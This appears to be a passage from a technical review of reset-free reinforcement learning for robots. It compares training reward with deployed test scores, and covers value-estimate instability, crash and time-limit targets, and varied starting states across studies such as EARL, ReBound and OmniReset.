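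Practising how to undo a task limits lifetime reward. Suppose that the forward and backward policies each run for 300 steps, that closing the door takes 60, and that the backward policy opens it at once. A robot that closes the door every time then keeps it shut for 240 of every 600 steps and averages 0.40, while one that closes it once and then does nothing averages nearly 1. VaPRL may do better than forward-backward learning here because its early practice starts with the door almost shut, although Sharma and colleagues did not test this.

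From the start, the plain learner's store also held five demonstrations of closing the door. If each was as long as a test trial, they totaled 1,500 steps, under 1% of the store after the first 200,000 steps of practice. The demonstrations evidently did not make up for the lack of practice.

Tabletop organisation has the clearest reversal, since the plain method has the highest training reward and the lowest test score. The test result is fairly reliable, because the plain method trails the others by more than three standard errors. The ranking by training reward is less certain, because the plain method leads by about 0.75 standard errors over VaPRL, 1.7 over forward-backward learning and 2.7 over R3L.

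Sharma and colleagues attribute the plain method's good training scores to its incentive to stay at the goal, but this explanation fits the door much better than the mug. On the tabletop, an average of 0.012 means the mug was in the right place 1.2% of the time, or about 2,400 of every 200,000 steps. A robot that had reached the goal and stopped would have scored far higher. The researchers published no map of where the plain learner spent its time, so its behaviour on the tabletop remains unclear.

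The second table covers the tasks with graded rewards. Here the test score is the total reward over a trial, so it is on a different scale from the training score.

| Method | Kitchen, training | Kitchen, test | Light bulb, training | Light bulb, test | Pen, training | Pen, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −4.94 (0.44) | −2,705 (167) | −0.734 (0.024) | −239 (9) | −18.2 (2.4) | −1,041 (45) |
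| Forward-backward | −8.75 (0.41) | −2,733 (324) | −0.747 (0.014) | −242 (9) | −22.1 (1.3) | −986 (68) |
| R3L | −6.58 (0.31) | −2,639 (233) | 0.091 (0.026) | 729 (123) | −1.09 (0.02) | −186 (35) |
| Plain, with ordinary resets | not reported | 1,204 (204) | not reported | 2,029 (36) | not reported | −42 (3) |

The two measures agree on the light bulb and pen tasks, where R3L is far ahead and the other two methods are too close to tell apart. They also agree on peg insertion, where every method without frequent resets failed.

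On the kitchen task, the methods rank clearly by training reward but not by test score. The plain method is more than six standard errors ahead of forward-backward learning in training, but their test scores from fresh starts are almost the same, with no detectable benefit from the extra training reward. Both score far below the reference robot.

In the pen, the gap is reversed, and the plain method does better at test than in training. Its test return, divided by the 1,000 steps of a trial, is about −1.0 per step, compared with −18.2 in training. The reward falls as the robot gets further from its goal, and maps of the forward-backward learner's positions show that it could wander far away during long stretches without a reset. A test trial starts near the goals and probably ends before the robot can get that far.

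Choosing a method for each task by its training reward would have led to one serious mistake, on the tabletop task. On the door, light bulb and pen tasks, it would have selected a method that tested well or at least better than the others, and on the remaining two tasks no method worked. Training reward is a much worse guide to whether a robot has learned the task at all. The robot that scored 0.373 in training on the door task could not close the door, although that score suggests some progress.

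### Unstable value estimates over long runs

Long runs without resets can also harm learning for reasons unrelated to staying at the goal. Sharma and colleagues showed this with two simpler simulated bodies, a cheetah that learns to run and a fish that learns to swim to a target. They trained both with soft actor-critic and varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps.

The cheetah's test performance fell drastically as resets became rarer. In theory the interval between resets should make no difference, because the cheetah runs on an endless plane, has nothing to undo and can keep improving its gait indefinitely. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of bootstrapping and neural networks. With bootstrapping, each state's value estimate depends on the next state's, in a chain of 100,000 steps or more. Because updating a network's estimate for one state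 also changes its estimates for similar states, an error in one estimate can spread to the estimates it depends on.

The remedy breaks the chain by training the estimate towards the reward r alone at every 1,000th step, instead of the usual r + γV(s′). This misrepresents the task, because it assigns no value to anything after that step, but it gives the network a fixed number to learn from. The change effectively solved the cheetah's problem. The fish still got worse as resets became rarer, and unlike the cheetah, it has to leave its target before it can practise reaching it again.

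The plain method in the main EARL comparison already includes this remedy, so unstable estimates are a less likely explanation for its failure on the door, though the remedy may have worked less well there than on the cheetah. Unstable estimates would probably also have lowered the training reward, because the robot acts on the same estimates during training, so they are a poor explanation for a robot that collects plenty of reward and then fails its tests.

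Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* that when two policies take turns, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping at each switch. How often a state comes just before a switch depends on both policies, so if bootstrapping stops there, the forward policy's estimate for that state will shift whenever the backward policy changes its behaviour. In their experiments, performance dropped significantly when they removed bootstrapping at the switches.

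### Tests from unfamiliar starting positions

Deployed evaluation depends on the choice of ρ. Sharma and colleagues retested the final tabletop policies from starting states spread uniformly over the whole range instead of the usual narrow set. The policy trained with VaPRL lost 2% of its performance, the forward-backward policy lost 14.3%, and the reference policy, trained with a reset every 200 steps, lost 37.4%. If these percentages are relative to the scores in the first table, the new scores are about 0.96, 0.81 and 0.50.

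The likely reason is that resets kept the reference robot near its usual starting positions and the goal. The forward-backward learner strayed into the corners of the table, which made learning harder but gave it practice recovering from unusual positions. This result comes from one simple task. Leaving the usual positions did not help on peg insertion, where the forward-backward learner's peg got stuck around the goal box and the final policy failed every test.

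Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit in much larger models when resets were less frequent but not extremely rare. They compared models trained with a reset every 80 steps to models trained with a reset every 320 steps, testing both on crowded scenes absent from training. With objects placed close together or touching, SpatialVLA succeeded 64.3% of the time after training with less frequent resets and 55.2% with more frequent ones. OpenVLA succeeded 59.3% and 55.4% of the time. The advantage grew when the robot had to do several tasks in a row without a reset. On the second task of a familiar sequence, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training with less frequent resets, compared with 26% after training with more frequent ones.

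### When lifetime reward is the goal

For some robots, continuing evaluation is clearly the better measure. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to keep a floor clean while it learns. Its owner cares how clean the floor is from day to day. A forward-backward learner would sweep the floor and then spread the dirt again to practise, so it might learn to sweep very well but leave the house dirty in the meantime. Lifetime reward reflects how dirty the floor is during training, unlike a test from a fresh start.

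They go further and describe continuing evaluation as the measure to aim for whenever a robot works continuously in a changing environment. They think separate tests are necessary because robots need many trials to learn and nobody is available to reset the scene for each one. If a robot could adapt to a new home within a few attempts, a person could reset the scene each time. At a waste-sorting plant, new items might arrive all day, and the robot could practise by doing its job. In such cases the robot can learn at work, and its lifetime reward is a fair score.

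This argument is convincing for the cleaning robot because it learns in the home where it works, but it is weaker for a robot that trains in a laboratory and then works elsewhere. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues observe that robots in use often face the same assigned task repeatedly, even where nobody could arrange resets for their training.

### What later systems report

Later work on reset-free robots has mostly adopted deployed evaluation. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) defines both measures and uses the deployed one, because an algorithm can collect large rewards in training without learning the best policy. The paper's method, MEDAL, changes the target of the backward policy. A classifier learns to distinguish states in the demonstrations from states the backward policy visits, and the policy earns reward for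 reaching states that the classifier labels as demonstration states. The robot therefore begins some attempts close to the goal and others far from it. MEDAL scored 0.98 on the tabletop, 1.00 on the door and 0.40 (standard error 0.16) on the peg. Every other method tested without frequent resets scored 0.00 on the peg.

Patil and colleagues follow the EARL test schedule for their method, RISC, and contrast their aim with maximising reward over a learner's lifetime. RISC alternates between forward and backward attempts, and the robot can turn around early when it is confident of reaching its current goal. Confidence is scored as γ^t, where t is the number of steps the robot would need. With γ = 0.99, a goal 20 steps away scores 0.82 and one 200 steps away scores 0.13. Turning around early saves time by cutting short attempts that would probably have succeeded, but the robot gives up reward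 it could easily have collected. The feature meant to speed up RISC's learning would therefore lower its lifetime reward. RISC matched or beat the best earlier reset-free results on the tabletop, door and peg tasks, and Patil's group now considers the first two nearly too easy to separate good methods.

Researchers have used the same kind of test on real hardware. In *Don't Start From Scratch*, Walke, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm on pick-and-place tasks with forward and backward skills drawn from earlier tasks. In one task, each attempt lasted up to 20 steps, and a person reset the scene every 400 steps during training but after every trial during evaluation. Wu and colleagues also train continuously and test from fresh starts, using success during training only as a diagnostic.

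*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids much of the difference between training and test by automating the resets. AI coding agents write programs that restore the scene and check the outcome, then use these programs to improve a robot's policy. Every trial starts from a prepared scene, so a robot cannot raise its score by staying at a finished task. In the pin-insertion task, the agents' target was 50 consecutive successes in real-world trials.

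The reported success rates, up to 99%, still depend on how a trial begins and ends. The reset can place the robot at the start of the hardest part, for example with a pin already gripped above the hole. A trial also allows up to eight retries. If eight attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of them would complete 99% of its trials. Xiao and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that recovering from a failed attempt is part of the skill. This is reasonable, but their figure can't be compared with a success rate for single attempts.

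In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score for a real arm that practises largely by itself. Their system, FIND, has eight tasks in four pairs. The tasks in each pair undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene and favours those with low recent success rates. It also classifies each attempt as a success or failure by comparing images from before and after. In one six-hour run the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times.

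By the end of training, the success rate over recent practice attempts was 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across five runs. In separate trials, judged by people and not used for training, success rose from 55% to 71.9%. Each check used 20 trials per task in every run, or 800 trials in all. The two final scores differ by less than the variation between runs, even though the judges and scene arrangements were different.

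FIND's design probably explains much of this agreement. The robot has to open a closed drawer before it can earn any more reward from it, and the schedule sends the robot back to the tasks it does badly, so its practice covers much of what the tests cover. Paired tasks do not guarantee agreement, though. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a low-cost arm with two such tasks. The arm's placing policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials from hand-placed starts but in only 28 of 47 attempts during unattended practice.

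## Simulated bodies and a model racing car trained as one unending task

The robot hand that stopped at its goal scored well in training because it was stuck where the reward was high. Robots that train without resets can also get stuck where the reward is low. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated bodies on unending tasks and scored them by average reward per step, as in continuing evaluation.

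The experiments compared four standard algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC), DDPG, TD3 and PPO. The robot hand also used SAC. DDPG and TD3 learn one preferred action for each state and add random noise to it during training. PPO learns from a batch of steps, then discards it and collects another. Each algorithm had ten runs of 3 million steps on each task. Some tasks had no resets, some reset the body whenever it fell or flipped over, and some let the learner choose when to reset.

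### What rare resets add

In the five tasks without resets, a snake-like swimmer and a four-legged "ant" had to move forward quickly, a humanoid had to stand up from the floor, an arm had to reach for targets, and an arm had to push an object. In all five, the robot can in principle recover from any position.

Wan and colleagues then trained the same bodies with a 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 chance of a reset at each step. The table shows how much the best of the three rates increased each algorithm's margin over random actions.

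| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Ant walking | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
| Reaching | no valid figure | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pushing | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

SAC's gain of 201% on standing up means its margin over random actions tripled. Picking the best of three rates slightly overstates the benefit of resets, and the largest percentages partly reflect how little the swimmer learned without them. Still, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs of the first three tasks without resets.

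Resets made almost no difference to reaching and pushing, probably because these tasks already include some variety. The reaching target moves every 50 steps and the object to be pushed jumps to a new place every 100 steps, so the arm must repeatedly start from a different position.

### A humanoid on the floor and a swimmer that kept turning

Wan and colleagues plotted the states that two of the learners visited during the first million steps to find out what went wrong. The humanoid, trained with DDPG, kept its torso at nearly the same low height and angle for long periods. Its reward depends mainly on torso height, so it received little reward in this posture, but its exploration was too weak to find a way to get up. A random reset moved it out of that posture.

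This trap is easier to detect than being stuck at a goal because the humanoid's training curve stays low. An engineer can see that something is wrong without running a separate test.

When the swimmer was trained with TD3 and without resets, the angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns. After each full turn the body is back in the same position, but the network receives a new number for the angle. The swimmer therefore visited a wider range of states than it did with resets, and learned less. Resets helped the swimmer by keeping its practice within a small range of states, whereas the robot hand had needed more variety.

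Wan and colleagues checked this by wrapping the angles so that the network always received a value between −π and π, without changing the physics. The gains were 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. If these percentages use the same baseline as the table, wrapping helped DDPG far more than random resets did, and gave TD3 and SAC about three-quarters of the benefit of resets. Much of the apparent need for resets came from the simulator giving the network unwrapped angles.

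This kind of trap lowers the training reward, so a learner can detect it by monitoring the reward. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained a simulated two-jointed arm that earned 100 each time it reached a target, which then moved. They avoided the usual reward for being close to the target because the arm could have maximised it by hovering nearby without ever reaching the target. Without regular resets, the arm often stood still or jammed against a joint limit.

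Farrahi and Mahmood's remedy compares the average reward over successive periods of 100 steps. Whenever the latest average is no higher than the one before, the algorithm puts more weight on random actions. This recovered the lost performance on the arm and on an ant in a narrow corridor. It also worked on a real arm that had to keep a ball on a screen from falling, although they did only one run there. The rule might also help a robot that is stuck at a goal, because a steady reward of 1 beside a shut door is not rising either. They did not test that case.

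### Policies that fall more often and earn more

Some robots cannot recover from a fall, so the simulator has to stand them up again. If a reset reduces the reward only slightly, the learner may come to rely on resets. Farrahi and Mahmood give an example with the hopper, a one-legged body that gets a reward of 1 for each step without a fall, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. They trained it with SAC in two ways. In the episodic version, rewards after a fall did not count towards the value of an action. In the unending version, the reset was treated as another step, and later rewards counted too.

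In most runs the unending version earned a higher average reward. But its return between resets was below 1,000, about what a hopper gets for standing still until the 1,000-step time limit. It could raise its average by diving forward, falling, and diving again once the simulator stood it back up, because a dive is faster than a hop. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. The unending version then hopped as well as the episodic one.

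Wan and colleagues found the same trade-off in a milder form. They trained five bodies to run forward, with a penalty of 10 for each reset, and then ran the finished policies for 10,000 steps. The humanoid trained with TD3 on the unending task earned a reward of 7.92 per step and fell about 112 times. The humanoid trained on separate episodes earned 5.67 per step and fell 0.4 times on average. Random actions earn about 4.6 per step.

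Which policy is better depends on whether something will pick the robot up after a fall. If a test lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends at the first fall, and falls are evenly spaced, the first humanoid lasts about 90 steps and collects a reward of roughly 700, while the second usually lasts the whole test and collects about 5,700. Over all 20 combinations of body and algorithm, the policy from the unending task had the higher average reward in 16 and more resets in 13, though some of these differences are within the noise.

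A further experiment suggests that the humanoid does not have to fall often to move fast. Wan and colleagues compared reset costs of 1 and 100 and left the cost out of the scores, so that both were on the same scale. With TD3, raising the cost cut the humanoid's falls from 275 to 5.5 and increased its reward per step from 6.21 to 7.78. With SAC, falls dropped from 215 to 2 and the reward barely changed. The lower cost had evidently let the learners settle on gaits that were no faster, and in one case slower.

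A high reset cost does not always help. With DDPG, the ant's reward dropped from 7.13 to 4.60 per step, and the ant fell slightly more often. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the reset cost as a setting to tune as well as a measure of how much a fall matters.

Letting the learner choose its own resets worked about as well as automatic resets in many cases, but on the humanoid all four algorithms did considerably worse. The DDPG policy requested about 3,120 resets in 10,000 steps and received a reward of 4.10 per step, less than random actions receive with automatic resets.

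The rule for falls can affect which robot an engineer builds. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, trained controllers for 100 simulated bodies and scored them all with the same test. Only the training rule differed. One version reset the robot when its torso dropped below half its starting height, and another never reset it after a fall. The two rankings of the bodies had a correlation of 0.21, whereas chance differences between training runs alone would have given about 0.89.

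Some of the bodies could hardly train under the strict rule, because each trial begins with a short drop that took them below the limit almost at once. Without the 11 worst affected, the correlation was still only 0.25. Qiu and colleagues also compared training without fall resets to training with a looser limit, at 20% of the starting height. Removing the resets cut reward by 45% for bodies that had evolved on flat ground and by 16% for those that had evolved on rough ground. The difference may arise because evolution on rough ground had already selected bodies that cope with awkward positions.

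### A crash penalty that the reward never states

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast on a real track with no human help beyond placing the car and changing batteries. The car senses the walls with a laser scanner and takes 20 actions a second. When it crashes, a fixed controller backs it away from the wall, usually within a few seconds, and the learned policy takes over again. The reward at each step is the car's speed as a fraction of 10 m/s. The penalty for a crash is ten times that fraction just before impact.

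Most algorithms treat a crash as the end of the task. For the action that caused it, they train the value estimate towards the reward r alone:

usual target = r

ReBound instead treats the crash and the recovery as one long step. If recovery takes n steps and the policy resumes in state s′, then

ReBound target = r + γ^(1+n) V(s′)

To see the difference, suppose that the car will crash c steps from now, counting the step that causes the crash. Let G be the return from the moment it starts driving again. The car earns nothing during recovery, so its full return is

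(discounted rewards up to and including the crash) + γ^(c+n) G

The usual target includes only the part in brackets. Honda and colleagues call the missing amount, γ^(c+n) G, the hidden collision penalty because it adds to the penalty for crashing but does not appear in the reward.

Crashing does have a real cost in lost time, which we can find by imagining a car that recovers instantly. Its later driving would be worth γ^c G. Relative to that, the two targets lose

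usual target: γ^c G

ReBound target: (1 − γ^n) γ^c G

With γ = 0.99, a crash at the next step, 40 recovery steps (two seconds) and a later return of 50, the usual target falls by 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. Since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67, ReBound's target falls by 0.33 × 49.5, or about 16.4. The hidden penalty is the difference, 33.1. On this reward scale, a return of 50 corresponds to driving steadily at 5 m/s. The stated penalty for a crash at that speed is 5, less than a sixth of the hidden penalty.

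It also grows as recovery gets faster. With 200 recovery steps instead of 40, it would be only 6.6, because the robot really would lose most of the later return to the delay. The usual target is therefore most misleading for robots that recover quickly.

A simpler correction is to continue the value estimate after the crash but discount it by a single step. Honda and colleagues call this the timeout method and trace it to RISC, the method of Patil's group. In the example, the only penalty for the crash would be the stated 5, as though the car recovered instantly.

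ReBound also uses *reward centering*, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. This removes most of the large amount that all value estimates share when they continue through every crash. Without centering, a car that averages a reward of 0.5 per step has a value of about 50 almost everywhere, and the network has to learn the small differences between good and bad positions on top of that. Wan and colleagues found that centering improved or maintained performance for all the algorithms they tried.

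### The car on simulated and real tracks

Honda and colleagues combined these targets with TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead using a learned model. They tested the finished policies without exploration noise from ten starting points on each course. A trial ended after 500 steps or at the first crash, so driving after a recovery did not count in the test, although it did in ReBound's training. The table gives the average return over five training runs and, in brackets, the share of trials that ended in a crash.

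| Simulated course | Controller without learning | Usual target | Timeout target | ReBound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the laboratory track | 7.6 (0%) | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| Moscow Raceway | 64.9 (100%) | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 144.4 (83%) | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

The laboratory track's 3 m/s speed limit caps the return at about 150, and ReBound came close to that. The controller without learning avoided crashes on this track by stopping in front of walls.

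The car crashed less after its training removed a penalty for crashing. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the targets. The usual target falls almost to zero just before a crash, and the network smooths over the drop, so its estimates are least accurate where a fast car most needs them. ReBound's target falls by only about a third, and the network follows it more closely. The timeout results suggest that lost time still needs to be penalized, since a car trained without that penalty drove too aggressively and crashed in every trial.

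Without reward centering, however, the corrected target scored lower than the usual target on all three courses. With SAC in place of TD-MPC2, the full method improved results on two courses but lowered the return on Oschersleben from 256.5 to 186.8. Plain SAC with the usual target beat the best result in the table for that course. The mathematics of the hidden penalty holds for any algorithm, but whether removing the penalty improves driving seems to depend on how the algorithm uses its value estimates.

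On the real 13-metre track, Honda and colleagues ran two kinds of test, each with ten trials.

| Method | Return when driving continues after crashes | Return up to the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Controller without learning | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Usual target | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| ReBound | 68.3 | 73.3 |

ReBound averaged 2.0 m/s and is far ahead of the other two methods on both measures. Of those two, the controller without learning clearly does better up to the first crash, while the learned policy has a small lead, which could be due to chance, when driving continues after a crash. An engineer choosing between them would need to know whether the car will be allowed to recover.

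ReBound's returns varied greatly across trials, with a standard deviation of about 60. Each learning method was trained only once on the real track. After further training on a 40-metre course, the car drove an average of 20.5 m per trial, about half a lap, compared with 5.6 m for the controller without learning.

### Time limits that are not part of the task

Researchers first looked closely at which endings are real when they studied time limits. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a limit can mean two different things. If the task really does end after a set time, the robot needs to know how much time is left. The researchers gave a simulated hopper this information in 300-step trials, and it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This is the best policy for that task but a bad one for a robot that has to keep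 hopping.

Often the time limit exists only to give the robot fresh starting positions. In that case, the value estimate should include rewards beyond the cut-off, using the usual target r + γV(s′). A hopper that can earn a reward of 1 per step indefinitely has a value of 100 when γ = 0.99. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending, the target for the last step is 1. The same posture has a target near 100 when it occurs earlier in a trial, so a network that doesn't receive the time as an input learns some average of the two.

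Pardo and colleagues used the corrected target to train a hopper on episodes of only 200 steps, and in testing it hopped for at least a million steps.

Programmers kept making the mistake for years, partly because the standard software, Gym, used a single signal for both kinds of ending. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a widely taught algorithm) handled the two kinds of ending correctly in July 2022. The software now uses separate signals for termination, a real ending, and truncation, an interruption from outside.

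The programmer still has to decide which endings count as terminations. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot falling down as one. That is reasonable if nobody will pick the robot up, but wrong, by Honda and colleagues' argument, if the robot recovers and carries on. A wrong target can also help in practice, as it did for the running cheetah of Sharma's group.

### Letting a robot continue after a collision

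The value target and the reset are separate choices. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the reset. They used SAC to train a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. As usual, each collision carried a penalty of 10 and ended the value estimate. But the robot stayed where it was and tried again, and the simulator moved it to a new scene only after a set number of collisions, called the budget.

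With a budget of two, the final success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one. The robot also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 36.7% less training. Any collision counted as a failure in these tests. Wang and colleagues think the usual reset removes the robot from difficult places just when it could learn most from them.

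A budget of 50 did worse than resetting after every collision. The robot could spend a long time pressed against one obstacle, much like the humanoid on the floor, and fill its store with nearly identical failures. Discarding collisions in which the robot's heading had changed by less than 3 degrees made the budget matter less. In the unfamiliar environment, the gap between the best and worst budgets shrank from 9.4 percentage points to 4.6.

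This method keeps the hidden penalty on purpose. Wang and colleagues argue that since a test ends at the first collision, rewards earned afterwards should not raise the value of the actions that led to it. Honda and colleagues also end their tests at the first crash, yet their car usually did better when those later rewards counted. The robots and tasks differ too much to settle the disagreement, and neither group tried both approaches on the same robot. The car's results suggest that a network may learn a slightly mismatched target more accurately and drive better as a result, even though a target that matches the test exactly is the natural choice.

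*Stubborn* (2026) trains a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements. Once the robot strays too far from them, each further step has a fixed probability of ending the episode. With a probability of 1 in 200, a fallen robot has an average of 200 steps to practise getting up.

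## Robot arms and walkers trained from narrow or wide sets of starting positions

Many of the robots described so far failed because nothing moved them back to a starting position. Ordinary resets solve that problem, but they let a robot practice only from positions an engineer has chosen. If every trial begins in nearly the same state, a robot can score well in both training and testing and still fail from almost anywhere else. Comparing the two scores does not reveal this weakness, because they agree.

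### Walkers that learned a single path

By 2017 many researchers were comparing their algorithms on the simulated walking and swimming tasks in OpenAI's Gym software. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained unusually simple policies on six of these tasks in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*. In the simplest policy, each motor command was a weighted sum of sensor readings plus a constant. This policy scored 5,234 on the two-legged walker, compared with 5,594 for a published neural network.

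This is partly because the benchmark required so little. Each trial began with the walker upright and close to its normal stride, and ended if it fell, so the walker practised only in a narrow range of states around one gait. Even a small push made it fall, and it could not get up again. Similarly, the swimmer could not return to its original heading if something turned it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then trained policies from a wider range of starting positions. Some walker trials began with the body lying face down, and swimmers began facing in random directions. Trials no longer ended at a fall, and the reward included a term for torso height or heading. To test the policies, the group pushed the walker and a hopper for half a second, which had not been done in training, turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each travelled. The policies trained from varied starts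 performed better than the others, including those whose trials also continued after a fall but always began in nearly the same state, so the improvement seems to have come from the varied starts and not just from the chance to keep moving after a fall.

There was similar evidence from a real robot arm. Montgomery, Ajay and colleagues (2016), in *Reset-Free Guided Policy Search*, trained a PR2 robot to fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, which could be anywhere in a space of 10 × 10 × 5 cm. An older method practised with nine fixed nail positions, and the new one with random positions. With the same number of trials, the new method did better on positions it had not seen. This is weaker evidence about the starts, because the learning algorithms also differed. (The "reset-free" of the title means that the method does not need exactly repeatable starts. Something still repositioned the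 nail for every trial.)

### Testing for memorisation

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the standard check for memorisation from the rest of machine learning, which is to test on examples that training did not include. In a simulator, the random seed determines how a trial starts, including where any target lies. They trained each policy on between 1 and 100 seeds, tested it on 100 others, and measured

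gap = (average return from the training starts) − (average return from 100 new starts)

In the Thrower task, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box that is in a different place for each seed. The table gives the average test return, with numbers closer to zero being better. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the starting state by 100 to take the robot outside its training range.

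| Number of training starts | New starts from the usual range | New starts multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −58.9 |

Training from five starting positions worked nearly as well as training from 100, and the wider test lowered the return by only 9 to 17 points. But the number of starting positions needed depends on the task. When the group put five boxes in the scene and told the arm which one to aim for, a gap remained even with 100 starting positions. With only one, the test score on this task rose at first and then fell as training continued.

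Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a policy could learn an arbitrary reward. They divided the states into three bands and multiplied the reward in some bands by a random number between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. A policy trained from one starting position learned to collect this reward, but one trained from 100 could not memorise them all and focused on the real task, provided that enough of the real reward remained. A high training return from a single starting position is therefore poor evidence that a robot has learned anything general.

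### OmniReset's four families of starting states

A simulator can start a trial in any physically possible state. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, by Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, describes OmniReset, a system that uses this ability to train robot arms on tasks such as inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table and fitting a drawer into its box. A robot that always starts with an empty gripper has to reach, grasp, carry and align the part before it gets any reward for finishing. Random actions almost never complete these steps in order, so OmniReset starts many trials partway through the task.

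The user specifies which object to move, where it should end up and the space the robot may work in. The software then generates four families of starting positions.

| Family | Where the object is | Where the gripper is |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | anywhere on the table | anywhere in the workspace |
| Near the object | anywhere on the table | close to a possible grasp, open or closed |
| Grasped | anywhere in the air | holding the object |
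| Near the goal | at the goal or slightly dislodged from it | close to a possible grasp |

To generate the starting positions, the software first computes 1,000 possible grasps of the object. It then puts the object in its finished position and applies small random forces to dislodge it, which produces states such as a peg halfway into its hole. It combines these grasps and positions into candidate starts. An impossible start can cause unphysical motion that disrupts learning, so the software rejects candidates in which solid parts overlap and runs the simulator for a few steps to let the others settle. It stores the resulting starts, and each training trial begins from one chosen at random.

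The process still needs some supervision. UW Lab's documentation page *Create a New Task* warns that the grasp calculation can fail on unusual shapes and that the overlap check can be inaccurate at millimetre scale.

All tasks use the same reward, with the same weights:

r = 1.0 × (task complete) + 0.1 × (closeness of gripper to object) + 0.1 × (closeness of object to goal) − penalties

Both closeness terms lie between 0 and 1, so together they add at most 0.2 per step. The penalties discourage large or jerky movements, and an abnormal robot state carries a penalty of 100. The formula does not prescribe a grasp or any other strategy.

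Yin and colleagues used PPO with more than 64,000 simulations running in parallel. Early in training, the robot fails from most starts, but such a large batch still includes many successes from near the goal. They say these successes stop the policy from forgetting what it has learned and let value spread backwards to earlier stages of the task. In the leg-twisting task, runs with fewer simulations made progress from near-goal starts, but only the larger runs learned the whole task from reaching starts.

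### Results from narrow and wide starts

Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset to three methods that learn partly from demonstrations, and gave each method 100 demonstrations by the finished OmniReset policy. BC-PPO always started from reaching states and was trained partly to copy the demonstrations. DeepMimic started at random points along a demonstration and earned extra reward for following it. Demo Curriculum also started along the demonstrations, but at points selected according to the robot's success rate.

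In the easy version of each task, the object started within a 2 cm square and the goal was fixed. The hard version used the full workspace, with listed object positions covering 25 × 60 cm, 375 times the area of the small square. The group published success rates as curves, all for reaching starts, from which the robot has to do the whole task. OmniReset reached high success rates on every task, while the other methods made some progress on the easy versions and struggled on the hard ones.

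For leg twisting, the researchers also measured success by the stage at which the robot started. The three other methods had moderate success from near the goal but rarely succeeded from reaching states, even though all of the test states came from their own demonstrations. An average over both kinds of start would suggest that the robot can sometimes do the whole task, when it can do little more than the end of it. In another test, which applied random forces to the starting state, the other methods got much worse after small disturbances, while OmniReset was barely affected by large ones.

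To check whether variety itself helped, the group trained the leg-twisting policy with narrow, moderate and broad ranges of grasps. With narrower ranges, the policy learned more slowly and had a lower final success rate. This is good evidence for varied grasps, but every range included all four families, so it does not show how much each one contributes.

For real robots, the group trained a second policy to imitate the first using only camera images and the robot's own recent movements. In one set of peg-insertion trials, this second policy succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a policy trained directly on 100 demonstrations. The camera policies succeeded only about 50% of the time even in simulation, so the difference between real and simulated physics is only part of the difficulty.

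In a longer evaluation, the robot worked continuously, making 41 attempts at the peg task and 52 at the drawer task in about 25 minutes each, and 55 at the leg task in 50 minutes. The group placed objects at random and included awkward cases, such as stacked objects or ones near the robot's base. An attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to intervene, so successes could include retries, as in the ENPIRE trials. The group counted first-try successes separately.

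### Why the mix of starts changes the training score

OmniReset's training score depends on how many trials begin near the goal, which is the designer's choice. Suppose that a policy succeeds in 90% of trials that start near the goal and 20% of those that start far away (all the numbers in this example are invented). If a share q of the trials start near the goal, then

training success rate = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

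| | Share of near-goal starts | Success from near | Success from far | Training success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mix | 25% | 90% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Same policy, more near-goal starts | 75% | 90% | 20% | 72.5% |
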